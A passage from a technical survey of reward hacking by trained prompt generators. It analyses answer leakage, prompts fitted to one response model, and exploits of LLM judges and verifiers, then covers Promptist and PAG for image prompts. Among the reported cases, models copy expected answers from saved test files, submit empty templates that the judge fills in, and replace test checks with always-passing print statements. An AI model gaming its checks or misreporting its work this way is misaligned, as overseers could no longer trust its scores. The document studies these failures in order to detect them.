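The clearest evidence of answer leakage comes from a model similar to a prompt generator. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter teacher model to explain mathematics and coding problems, given each question and its solution. The teacher's reward depends on the probability that a frozen student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the question and the explanation. The trained teacher's explanations are then used as training data for new students, whereas a prompt generator's text goes straight into the response model's prompt when the system is in use.

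Let $x$ be the question, $s$ the solution, $t$ the explanation, $\pi_\theta$ the teacher and $M$ the frozen student. The reward is

$$R = \Big[ \operatorname{avg} \log M(s \mid x, t) + \alpha \min \log M(s \mid x, t) \Big] - \lambda \Big[ \operatorname{avg} D + \alpha \max D \Big]$$

The first bracket averages the student's log-probability over all the tokens of the solution and adds a little weight for the least probable one. An explanation that repeats the solution scores very well here, because language models tend to assign high probability to text that is already in their context.

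The second bracket is meant to prevent this. At each token of the explanation, $D$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the student's. Both models condition on the question and the explanation so far, but only the teacher also conditions on the solution. Suppose the teacher gives the next token a probability close to 1. $D$ is about 0.7 if the student gives that token a probability of 0.5, and about 6.9 if the student gives it 0.001. The teacher therefore does best with explanations in which each step would seem natural to someone who doesn't yet know the answer. Cetin and colleagues set $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

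They then trained new teachers with parts of the reward removed and used each teacher's explanations to train new students. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

| Student's training data | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
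| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Teacher without the $\alpha$ terms | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Teacher without the second bracket | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

Without the second bracket, the teacher learned only to repeat the solution, and its students did worse than the model they started from. The drop on AIME 2024 was only one problem out of 30, but the drop on MATH 500 was about 52 out of 500. Removing the $\alpha$ terms caused a milder failure. The explanations grew to nearly twice the length of those in a rival dataset and contained many repeated steps, because extra easy tokens reduce how much a hard token affects the average.

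The usual KL penalty on drift from a reference teacher did not stop the copying, although Cetin and colleagues applied it with a weight of 0.04 in all of these runs. However, they moved the reference most of the way towards the current teacher every 32 steps, which makes the penalty weaker than one with a fixed reference. The term that did stop the copying compares the teacher with the student rather than with earlier versions of the teacher.

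Explanations can also leak in subtler ways. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students trained on reasoning from a writer who could see the answer with students trained on reasoning from one who could not. The first group stated an answer before deriving it in 48.7% of their responses to MATH-500, against 36.5% for the second. Even on problems that both groups finished, the first group scored 9.5 points lower with one student model and 21.1 points lower with a smaller one. Telling the writer to derive the answer first removed about two-thirds of the overall harm. This harm comes from training on the text, so a frozen response model would not pick up the habit, though it could still copy the answer.

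### Telling help from copying

Detecting leakage requires a definition of what counts as giving the answer away. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a tutor by reinforcement learning, uses a strict one. A judge rejects a conversation if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or sets out the whole solution so that only arithmetic remains. The rule also covers hints phrased as questions, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as performing the step.

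This rule would often be too strict for a prompt generator, because a good prompt might name the right method and the goal isn't to teach the response model. Leakage matters mainly if the generator won't have the answer when the system is in use, or if the designers want to know which model is solving the problems.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether hints give away the answers to multiple-choice questions. A separate model tries to pick the right answer from the four options alone, without the question or the picture, then tries again with the hint added. If the hint gives the answer away, accuracy should rise. With hints from the paper's trained generator, accuracy did not rise significantly, and none of the 100 hints that were read revealed the answer. A filter had already screened the training data for leaks, flagging 8.4% of the first drafts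 for revision because of leakage or other faults.

Teacher models that have seen the answer seem to leak it more often. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a judge checked the advice of several teacher models and found leaks in no more than 5% of replies. The rate was consistently lower when the teacher had not seen the answer or solution. A low rate under ordinary instructions is only partly reassuring, because rewarding leaks in training could make them common.

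*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more mathematical measure. Let $P_h(y)$ and $P(y)$ be the probabilities of a response with and without the hint, and let $p_h$ and $p$ be the corresponding chances of a correct response. The *hint reliance* is the average of the log-ratio over correct responses given with the hint:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_h,\; y \text{ correct}} \left[ \log \frac{P_h(y)}{P(y)} \right] = \log \frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\text{KL}}$$

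This divergence, between the correct responses given with the hint and those given without it, can't be negative, so $p \ge p_h e^{-\rho}$. If the response model is right 80% of the time with the hint and $\rho = 0.5$, it must be right at least about 49% of the time without it. If $\rho = 5$, this lower bound falls to about 0.5%.

The method was designed for hints that help a model during training and are then removed, so low reliance on them is clearly good. A prompt generator's prompts stay in place, so high reliance may only mean that a prompt is very useful. The measure also requires the response model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. It could still help an auditor choose which prompts to read first.

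### Prompts that fit one response model

A prompt with no nonsense or answers in it may still work mainly because it corrects one model's habits. Suppose a response model always writes 20% fewer words than requested. A generator rewarded for 1,000-word reviews will learn to ask for 1,250 words. If another model follows the same request exactly, its review will be 25% too long and will earn 0.8 under the length reward above.

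Singhal and colleagues tested for this on Enigmata. Their generator had trained only with gpt-oss-20b. For each new response model, they collected fresh records of its work, had the generator write ten prompts from them, and scored the prompts on that same model. They were therefore testing whether the generator could adapt to a new model, which is a gentler test than reusing the old prompts unchanged. The average changes from the baseline prompt, in percentage points, were:

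| Response model | Average change |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (used in training) | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | +1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −1.7 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | −2.7 |
| gemma-4-26b | −3.4 |

The skill carried over well to a much larger model from the same family but hardly at all to the other families. Singhal and colleagues also report that the best of the ten prompts gained 8.5 points on gpt-5-nano and 2.8 on gemma-4-26b. These figures are slightly inflated because they picked the best prompt by its score on the test set. With 565 questions, the best of ten equally good prompts could beat their average by up to about three points by chance.

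The training data may have encouraged this fit. Singhal and colleagues kept a training question only if gpt-oss-20b answered it correctly more often with good prompts than with weak ones. In some cases, this filter removed up to half of the questions. It makes training more efficient, but it also selects the questions on which better prompts help this particular model.

Asawa and colleagues got better results when they moved their generators to new models:

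- On tax problems, a generator trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. This is a larger gain than the 12 points it brought GPT-4.1 mini, though the test set had only 25 problems, so it amounts to fewer than five of them.
- On software repairs, a generator trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash cut the average number of steps from 31.7 to 26.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 8.1 to 7.1 for GPT-5, without reducing the share of problems solved. The trained advice was often a specific search command, which any competent model can run.
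- On review length, a generator trained with GPT-4o mini raised the reward of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 0.433 to 0.836.

The two systems differ in too many ways to say why one transferred better. Advisor Models writes advice for each input, and much of it contains facts about the task or the user, such as Matei's preference for short reviews. These facts are just as useful to another model. RLPE's prompts have to work for every puzzle, so they are mostly general instructions on how to reason, and models may differ more in how they respond to those.

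### Why a lost gain is hard to interpret

A smaller gain on a new model may mean that the generator has fitted its prompts to the old one, or that the new model had less room to improve. A model that already answers 95% of questions correctly can gain at most five percentage points from any prompt.

In translation from Kalamang, advice raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues attribute much of the difference to limited room for improvement, because a human expert scores 51.6. With the expert's score as the ceiling, the advice closed 69% of the gap for GPT-4o mini and 30% for GPT-5, so limited room explains part of GPT-5's smaller gain but perhaps not all of it.

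Claude 4.5 Haiku went from 40.2 to 45.1 with the same advice. The three models began 13 points apart and finished within three points of one another. One possible explanation is that the advice contained much of the translation, so it mattered less which model wrote the final version. A seven-billion-parameter model trained to translate directly reached 42.4, so a small generator could plausibly produce much of a translation itself. This explanation is a guess, because the examples of advice that Asawa and colleagues print come from other tasks.

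The review-length task gives better evidence of fitting, because a lack of room for improvement can't explain the result. The advice raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 0.433 to 0.836 out of 1, while GPT-4o mini reached 0.94. GPT-5 also scored lower than GPT-4o mini on this task and on another where the advice concerned the style of mathematical solutions. Asawa and colleagues say this is because the advice is "especially tailored" to GPT-4o mini.

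RLPE's losses need a different explanation. A strong model with no room to improve should perform the same as before, so if the losses are real, the prompts did some harm. Claude-haiku-4-5 ran with a large reasoning budget, and instructions meant for a model that reasons too briefly may only have interfered with its reasoning. But that wouldn't explain why gpt-5.4-nano and gemma-4-26b also did worse, since they ran at low effort, as gpt-oss-20b did. The harm may not come from training the generator, because Asawa and colleagues' untrained generator also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on tax problems.

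Two more comparisons would help settle the matter. The first is to give the new models prompts from the untrained generator. If these prompts do just as much harm, training did not cause it. The second is to train another generator directly with one of the new models. If it gains a lot where the transferred generator gained nothing, there was room for improvement, and the first generator had fitted its original response model. The second comparison is expensive. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training with a frontier model on 200 examples would take 32,000 calls and cost thousands of dollars.

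### Side effects on other abilities

Advice from a prompt generator could make a frozen response model's answers worse in ways that the reward doesn't measure. Although a frozen model can't forget anything, the advice changes what the model focuses on. On the software repairs, for example, an untrained generator that encouraged efficiency reduced the average number of steps from 19.1 to 13.7 but also lowered the share of problems solved from 61.2% to 52.6%. The reward in that task covered both speed and success, and after training the share returned to 61.2%, with an average of 14.4 steps.

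Asawa and colleagues looked for such damage in a task whose reward did not measure it. They trained a generator to help GPT-4o mini write mathematical solutions in the style each student prefers. For example, some students like questions addressed to the reader, and some like to see several methods. A judge gave 1 point for meeting both of a student's preferences, 0.4 for meeting one and 0 for meeting neither. It gave no points for correctness, so the generator could have sacrificed correctness for style.

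Accuracy on MATH-500 was essentially the same as GPT-4o mini's without advice, and this was also true for the generator trained on review length. A further test with a newer response model showed no loss on MATH-500, Kalamang translation or a programming benchmark.

The result for the mathematics generator is more informative because its advice concerns the solutions in which errors would appear. Advice about the length of a review has little to do with algebra, and a good model can ignore it. Side effects are still easy to check for on MATH-500 because every problem has a known answer. The reward for reviews depended only on word count, so a review could be exactly the right length and still be bad.

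## How can it exploit the reward model or judge that scores the response?

A prompt generator usually can't address the scorer directly, but it can tell the response model to write something that the scorer overrates, such as confident language. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to any confident-sounding response, correct or not, and 10% of responses sound confident at first. If the generator adds "answer with complete confidence" to its prompts and the share rises to 90%, the average score goes up by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If each correct answer earns one point, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% would add only 0.10, so training would reinforce the instruction about tone more strongly.

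In general, such an instruction gains $(b - a)\,\delta$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of responses with the overrated feature without and with the instruction, and $\delta$ is the size of the scorer's error. The exploit therefore needs both a flaw in the scorer and a response model that follows the prompt.

### A generator trained to raise a judge's score

The most direct evidence comes from *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes a deliberate attack on language-model judges. The attack used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes preambles, short texts added to the prompt of a frozen response model, with the judge's score for the response as the reward. Earlier attacks edited finished responses to suit the judge. Response models given the trained model's preambles got higher scores than existing methods achieved, and the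 gain carried over to response models and judges not used in training.

So a generator can learn a judge's preferences even though it influences the response only through a frozen model. An ordinary training run might not have the same result, since the aim here was to exploit the judge. It is also hard to tell from judges' scores alone how much of the gain was undeserved, because a good preamble can improve the answers and the new judges may share the old one's biases.

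The other well-documented cases involving text are less direct evidence, because they come from prompt search or from trained models that write their own answers. They show which flaws an optimiser can find, but not how often a trained prompt generator would find them.

### Copying the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes several months of prompt search in commercial use, mostly for reviewing contracts. In the compliance tasks, the response model decides whether a clause breaks the rules, quotes the offending words and explains the problem. A program checks the decision and the quotation, and a judge compares the explanation with one from a human reviewer. A second language model, the optimiser, uses the failures to propose changes to the prompt.

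The judge gave too much weight to particular words. In one case, the response model and the human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The model objected because the contractor couldn't control revenue, and the reviewer because the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

The optimiser then exploited this judge by changing the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. As mentioned earlier, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision at finding defects stayed the same.

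Some of this gain may have been deserved, because the judge had been failing correct explanations over their wording. The original 23.1% was therefore probably too low. But the new score isn't informative either, because the preamble would help a bad explanation just as much.

The exact figures also call for caution because each pass rate comes from a single run. Each compliance task has fewer than 20 test cases, and no number of cases below 20 can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the judge probably scored different sets of cases in the two measurements, unless the figures pool several tasks. Wahi cites the same example in the later comparison of weights, selection and prompts, so the two mentions count as one observation.

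Judges can also overrate features that are harder to spot than a stock phrase. In the same project, a judge rated code from 1 to 5. One service never released the memory it used, and the judge gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the library's error handling as defensive. The code looked tidy in both cases. A generator rewarded by this judge could raise its score by asking for clear names and helpful comments, without getting the response model to fix any faults.

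### Breaking the scoring program

Other exploits in these production systems involved the software and data around the judge. These cases also come from prompt search.

In an early prototype, the optimiser was revising the code-rating judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The judge was therefore the response model, and a program scored it by the average distance between its ratings and the human ratings. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the program selected the broken prompt as the best, and only a human check caught the mistake.

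A constant guess can have a lower average error than the judge's real ratings if those ratings are too generous. If human experts give three projects 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 5 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.67. Giving every project a 3 cuts the error to 0.67, although it contains no information about which project is better.

A second failure came from incorrect labels. The software that imported the human reviews marked a clause as acceptable unless the record contained a particular piece of text, so an agreement that lacked required tax clauses went into the test data as compliant. The response model correctly flagged the omission, but the scorer counted this as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which made the model's output match the labels better but made it worse at reviewing agreements.

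A third failure came from giving response models access to files. Some of them found saved results from earlier tests, read the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis test, including one that no honest answer could pass because its author had mistakenly marked an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Without file access, the score was 32 of 47 (68.1%).

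The response models did this without any change to the prompt, but a prompt can also encourage it. Three of the optimiser's proposed revisions included instructions for the response model to read files or run commands, and an automatic check rejected all three. A trained generator could learn to write such instructions if they led the response model to answer files and nothing blocked them.

### Rewriting the request to make it easier to pass

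A prompt can also raise the score by replacing the user's request with a narrower one. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), who published RLPE several months later, looked for this in two prompt-search systems. Their own system, PrefPO, uses one language model to compare the outputs of two prompts and another to rewrite the prompt that lost. The other system, TextGrad, repeatedly revises a single prompt.

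Both systems worked on IFEval, a benchmark of requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. Singhal and colleagues kept the 148 requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts, and called this set IFEval-Hard. For each request, the systems searched for a rewording that would make GPT-4o pass more reliably.

In one case, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Other rewrites lowered a word limit from 300 to 200 or banned words that the user had never mentioned. The systems looked for a prompt that passed 20 times out of 20, which encouraged such safety margins. If attempts are independent, a prompt that passes 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20.

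Whether this is an exploit is debatable. A response with 65 sentences contains at least 50, so the program is right to pass it, and asking for a few more than necessary may be sensible when the model miscounts. Singhal and colleagues argue that the extra restrictions make responses worse in ways the score doesn't capture. This seems plausible, since 15 extra sentences could easily be padding, but they measured pass rates and prompt quality, not response quality.

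To count these rewrites, they asked GPT-4.1 three times whether each prompt restricted the form of the response more than the original conditions required, and took the majority answer. The table shows the results, including those for a version of PrefPO instructed to make minimal changes. The last column is a rough estimate of how many prompts the judge would flag if only length mattered.

| Prompts | Average length (original = 1) | Flagged | Expected from length alone |
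|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1.0 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 2.2 | 31% | 26% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 | 37% | 47% |
| TextGrad | 14.7 | 86% | 87% |

The calculation assumes that every stretch of text as long as an original prompt has the same 12.8% chance of containing something the judge flags. A prompt $L$ times as long then has a $1 - 0.872^{L}$ chance of being flagged. This estimate is crude, because lengths vary a lot within each system, but it is close to TextGrad's actual rate.

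Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO does better than TextGrad partly because comparing two outputs leads to more cautious edits than criticising one. But the figures fit a simpler explanation about as well, that TextGrad writes much longer prompts. TextGrad's extra restrictions may still be real, since a longer prompt has room for more of them.

Another reason for caution is that the judge flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had changed. One flagged request asked for startup ideas for developing regions, and the judge flagged its instruction to answer in English. Singhal and colleagues say that the differences between systems mean more than the absolute rates.

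No one checked the judge's verdicts by hand. Sixteen people at the company rated some prompts for readability and related qualities, but not for hacking. The judge's three votes were usually unanimous, but this shows only that it was consistent, not that it was right. Singhal and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they built PrefPO, defined hacking and wrote the judge's instructions. The ranking of the systems is probably correct, because the same judge applied the same rule to all of them, but 86% and 37% are poor estimates of how often each system hacks.

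### Betting on a lopsided test set

Some exploits work even if the scorer marks every answer correctly. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one from a prompt search on Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. Each question asks about three people, and the answer for each person is yes, no or unknown. "Unknown" is sometimes right, but the response model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used it far too readily.

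One of the best prompts from the search told the response model to "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely" and falsely stated that these puzzles always have definite answers. Melcer and colleagues tested each of the prompt's eight sections alone, then the prompt with each section removed, running every test five times. The section with this instruction affected accuracy. They call this *prevalence hacking*, because it sacrifices accuracy on a rare answer to improve accuracy on the common ones.

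Suppose there are 100 puzzles about one person each, and "unknown" is the correct answer to ten of them. The response model answers "unknown" 40 times, including all ten times it is correct. If a prompt bans that answer, the model loses those ten points but has to give a different answer to the other 30 puzzles. If it gets half of them right, it gains 15 points, so the score rises by five. But on a new set in which half the correct answers were "unknown", the same ban would cap the score at 50%.

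Melcer and colleagues traced the instruction to a mistake by a critic, a language model that marked the training answers without the answer key. The response model had answered "unknown" for all three people in one puzzle. The critic wrote that all three were telling the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. This and similar feedback led the optimiser to add to the prompt that the puzzles always have definite answers. In runs where the optimiser was given the real answers, it usually wrote softer advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up. This advice was more accurate but raised the score less, because the response model often gave up early anyway.

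The instruction came from the critic's error, but it still scored well on a test that used the correct answers, because "unknown" was rare there too. A separate test set doesn't protect against this if it has the same imbalance as the training set.

In another experiment, Melcer and colleagues gave the optimiser wrong answers to the training questions. This did not significantly reduce test accuracy, although they did too few runs to rule out a small drop. They suggest that the search mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely learns anything from a particular question.

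In the contract system, by contrast, a wrong label led the optimiser to delete correct tax rules. The results may differ because the error in the contract labels matched a rule already in the prompt. The wrong answers in the experiment were mostly arbitrary, such as a correct sum with a random number added. No general instruction could reproduce them, and a short prompt can't easily hold a long list of unrelated mistakes. If this explanation is right, systematic scorer errors matter most for prompt generators.

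### Leaving the judge to write the answer

A judge that writes out its reasoning can do the task for the model it is scoring. This happened in *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), which trained the weights of a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to propose research ideas. The model received a research question drawn from a published paper. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, saw the question, the paper's abstract and the model's idea, and gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the abstract and 0 if it didn't.

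The model learned to submit an empty template, with "... your answer here ..." in place of an idea. The judge had been given the abstract, so as it reasoned it filled the gap with an idea that matched the abstract, and it gave the template a score of 1.

Average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data. It then climbed sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh pass, although the ideas had not improved. Salimi and colleagues found the trick by reading outputs that had earned full reward.

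The training method probably explains why the rise was so sudden. It is a variant of GRPO that compares eight ideas at a time and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all eight score 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. If one placeholder scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.125, so the placeholder gets an advantage of +0.875 and the others get −0.125 each. Placeholders then become more common, which leads to more rewards and faster learning.

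The first placeholder may have come from the model's instructions, which showed the required format with a bracketed gap where the idea should go. A model that copied this template too literally would have produced something close to the exploit by accident. Salimi and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty.

They fixed the problem by changing the judge. In the final version, two copies of gpt-oss-120b debate whether the idea matches and a third decides. The debaters are told not to invent an idea themselves if the one they are given is only a placeholder. On 177 examples labelled by experts, every idea the new judge accepted was a real match, compared with 85% for an earlier single-step judge. But the new judge also rejected 70% of the good ideas, up from 51%.

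The perfect score comes from a small sample, since the published figures imply that the judge accepted only about 17 of the 177 ideas. A judge whose approvals were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar collapse in another model trained to write answers. The model's outputs shrank to openings such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding these outputs. This judge also had a reference solution to compare them with.

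Both of these models wrote the text that the judge read. With a prompt generator, the response model writes that text, which makes the placeholder trick harder to discover. If the generator wrote an empty template, the response model would probably fill it in. To reproduce the exploit, the prompt would have to ask for a template as the response, for example "reply only with the words 'your answer here'". Most response models could easily do this, but an exploring generator seems unlikely to write such a prompt by chance, and a person reading it would notice at once.

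### What a verifier removes and what it leaves

A verifier that compares the final answer with a known value would have stopped several of these exploits. If a program only looks for the number 42, a confident tone or a favoured phrase doesn't raise the score, and the program can't complete an empty template.

However, a verifier can leave out something that matters, as the one for PlanBench omitted plan length. Wahi describes one that runs a program's visible tests but doesn't measure how much memory or time the program uses. A prompt generator could then score well by telling the response model to try every possibility, however slowly. A verifier also relies on its answer key and test set, so it would have rewarded both the deletion of the tax rules and the ban on "unknown".

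Even a simple, exact rule can reward worse answers. In the contract tasks, a program scored each quotation by dividing the number of different words it shared with the reference passage by the number of different words in the two combined, and failed anything below 0.50. Suppose the reference passage has 40 different words and the response model quotes only the 18 that matter. That quotation scores 18/40 = 0.45 and fails. A quotation of 75 different words that includes all 40 scores 40/75 = 0.53 and passes. A generator could raise the pass rate by asking for longer quotations, even if people found the shorter ones more useful.

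The verifier must also be out of the response model's reach. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding model that had permission to edit the program that tested its work. During reinforcement learning, it replaced the real checks with print statements that always passed. The model was given this access deliberately, to study reward hacking in a simple setting, and the paper notes that such permissions are usually easy to restrict. That model had to discover the trick during its own training, but a frozen response model with the same access might need only one sentence from the prompt generator telling it to edit the tests.

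## What has been found in text-to-image generation?

The evidence from image generation comes largely from trained prompt generators, unlike most of the cases in the last section. A language model rewrites the user's request, a frozen image model generates a picture from the new prompt, and one or more neural networks score the picture. Few requests for pictures have a correct answer that a verifier could check, so designers rely mostly on reward models.

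The rewriter outputs only text, so it can't put the finished image in the prompt the way rewriters in text tasks can leak the answer. It could still exploit the reward by writing prompts that add qualities the scorers overrate, at the expense of what the user asked for.

### Promptist's reward, term by term

The best-known early system is Promptist, which Hao, Chi and colleagues presented in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to write prompts for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to imitate prompts that people had polished by hand, using 360,000 pairs of plain and polished prompts, and then trained it by reinforcement learning.

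Let $x$ be the user's request, $p$ the rewritten prompt, $i_p$ a picture drawn from $p$ and $i_x$ a picture drawn from the original request. The reward, averaged over several pictures, is

$$R = \underbrace{g(i_p) - g(i_x)}_{\text{aesthetic gain}} + \underbrace{\min\big(20\,\text{CLIP}(x, i_p) - 5.6,\; 0\big)}_{\text{relevance}} - \underbrace{0.2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(p \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)}}_{\text{KL term}}$$

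CLIP is a pair of networks that measures how well a picture matches a text. The relevance term is zero when the similarity is 0.28 or more, and it falls by 0.2 for every 0.01 below that. The comparison uses the user's original prompt. If it used the rewritten one, the generator could turn "a wet roof" into "a mountain lake at sunset" and still receive the maximum relevance score. The cap at 0.28 removes the incentive to keep raising the similarity long after a person would consider the picture a good match.

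The function $g$ is a linear model on top of CLIP, fitted to human ratings to predict how attractive people would find a picture. Subtracting $g(i_x)$ does not block any exploit, because its average is the same for every rewrite of a given request. The aesthetic term also has no cap. Since both scorers rely on the same CLIP network, a picture that CLIP encodes inaccurately could score too highly on both.

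The KL term is meant to limit over-optimisation. It penalises divergence from GPT-2 as it was after the imitation stage, so it discourages nonsense strings but has much less effect on stock phrases that were already common in the polished prompts.

Even with these terms, very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures, especially when the request was only a word or two. Hao and colleagues therefore limited the length of the rewrites during training to a random value between 15 and 75 tokens.

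### What Promptist gained

The table shows the average scores on requests from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users.

| Prompt | Predicted aesthetics | CLIP similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Polished by hand | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 after imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Imitation accounted for 0.68 of the 0.79-point aesthetic gain. Reinforcement learning added the other 0.11 and recovered a little similarity. It made more difference on COCO, a set of image captions that look less like the polished prompts. The combined aesthetic and relevance score on COCO rose by 0.28 with imitation alone and by 0.48 when reinforcement learning was added.

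The pictures still match the request less well than before. The drop in relevance from 0.28 to 0.26 lowers the reward by 0.4 points, but the aesthetic gain of 0.79 outweighs it. The relevance term therefore penalizes drifting from the request but doesn't prevent it. Hao and colleagues consider 0.26 relevant enough, which is plausible, since the hand-polished prompts scored the same.

Both columns use the scorers that Promptist trained on, so the human evaluation is more informative. Three people compared pictures and generally preferred those made from Promptist's prompts to those made from the original requests. The comparison with hand-polished prompts was less favourable to Promptist. Hao and colleagues conclude that the aesthetic score measures quality only to some extent, and that human feedback would make a better reward. The published results count which pictures people found more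 pleasing, so they don't show whether the pictures matched what the user wanted.

In one printed example, Promptist added "digital painting, artstation, concept art" and similar phrases to "The roof is wet from the rain" (ArtStation is a website for professional illustrators). A user who wanted a photograph would get a painting, and the CLIP score might not drop, because the painting would still show a wet roof. Promptist probably began adding such phrases through imitation, since most of the polished prompts name an artist.

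### Rewriters that repeat the same phrases

Yun, Zhang and colleagues found in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) that Promptist tends to add much the same ending to every request. To test how much the trained network contributes, they collected its most frequent endings and attached them directly to new requests.

This simple rule did about as well as Promptist. It scored higher on COCO captions (0.75 against 0.65) and on five-word requests written by ChatGPT (0.82 against 0.76), and slightly lower on two collections of users' prompts. Hao and colleagues had tested a similar rule using common tags from human prompts, and the best of six combinations scored −0.20 on COCO, well below Promptist's 0.10. The two papers measure reward differently, but their results together suggest that Promptist learned some effective phrases in training and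 did little to adapt them to the request.

A generator may repeat one phrase because it improves almost every picture, which would be a useful discovery, or because the aesthetic scorer overrates a particular style of digital painting. Only the second would be reward hacking. Telling the two apart requires human raters or a scorer not used in training.

Yun and colleagues ran Promptist's method with two other reward models, ImageReward and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, a version of CLIP adjusted to predict which pictures people prefer). They trained a new generator on each one, so these aren't independent tests, but they do show that the repetition occurs with more than one scorer. Diversity, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of 16 prompts for the same request, fell from 0.14 after imitation to 0.02 with ImageReward and 0.03 with HPSv2. With HPSv2, the trained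 generator scored slightly worse on its own reward than the imitating model did.

They also gave the prompts to four other image models. On three of them, Promptist scored 0.04 to 0.07 below the imitating model. This is only weak evidence that Promptist had fitted its prompts to its original image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the differences are about as large as the variation between runs and Promptist had no advantage on these requests with that model either.

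### Sampling prompts in proportion to reward

Yun and colleagues' own system, PAG, aims to write many good prompts instead of one best prompt. It uses a *GFlowNet* (generative flow network), a model trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to a chosen weight. In PAG, the weight of a prompt is

$$W(p) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,p)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is Promptist's reward without the KL term and $\beta = 0.05$. If two prompts are equally likely under the reference generator and one scores 0.05 higher, PAG should write it about 2.7 times as often. If it scores 0.2 higher, PAG should write it about 55 times as often.

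The difficulty is that the generator writes one token at a time, while the reward arrives only when the prompt is finished. A GFlowNet solves this with a *flow* $F(s)$, the total weight of all the finished prompts that begin with the partial prompt $s$. Suppose "a cat," can continue only with "oil" or "photo", and the finished prompts down these two paths have total weights of 3 and 1. The generator should then choose "oil" 75% of the time. In general, the probability of each step should be the flow after it divided by the flow before it. Multiplying these fractions along a whole prompt cancels everything in between:

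$$\pi_\theta(p \mid x) = \frac{F(s_1)}{F(s_0)} \cdot \frac{F(s_2)}{F(s_1)} \cdots \frac{W(p)}{F(s_{T-1})} = \frac{W(p)}{F(s_0)}$$

$F(s_0)$ is the same for every rewrite of a request, so the probability is proportional to the weight, as intended. Adding up the weights of all possible prompts is infeasible, so a second network estimates the flow. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the squared difference between the two sides of $\log F(s) + \log \pi_\theta(t \mid s) = \log F(st)$, where $st$ is the partial prompt $s$ followed by token $t$.

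Yun and colleagues derive this target as the exact optimum of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. Promptist's penalty had a weight of 0.2, so its optimum should be more varied than PAG's: a prompt that scores 0.2 higher than another would be only 2.7 times as common. Promptist's repetition therefore seems to come more from how the training went than from the objective.

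A plain GFlowNet also became repetitive. Yun and colleagues noticed that more and more units in the network became inactive during training. They made three changes: they reset the last layer of the flow network every 2,000 steps, replayed high-scoring prompts more often, and fed in the reference generator's probabilities at every token. The table gives the reward, with prompt diversity in brackets.

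| Method | Lexica | DiffusionDB | COCO | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.64 (0.13) | 0.58 (0.13) | 0.54 (0.11) | 0.76 (0.19) |
| Promptist | 0.76 (0.09) | 0.76 (0.10) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.76 (0.12) |
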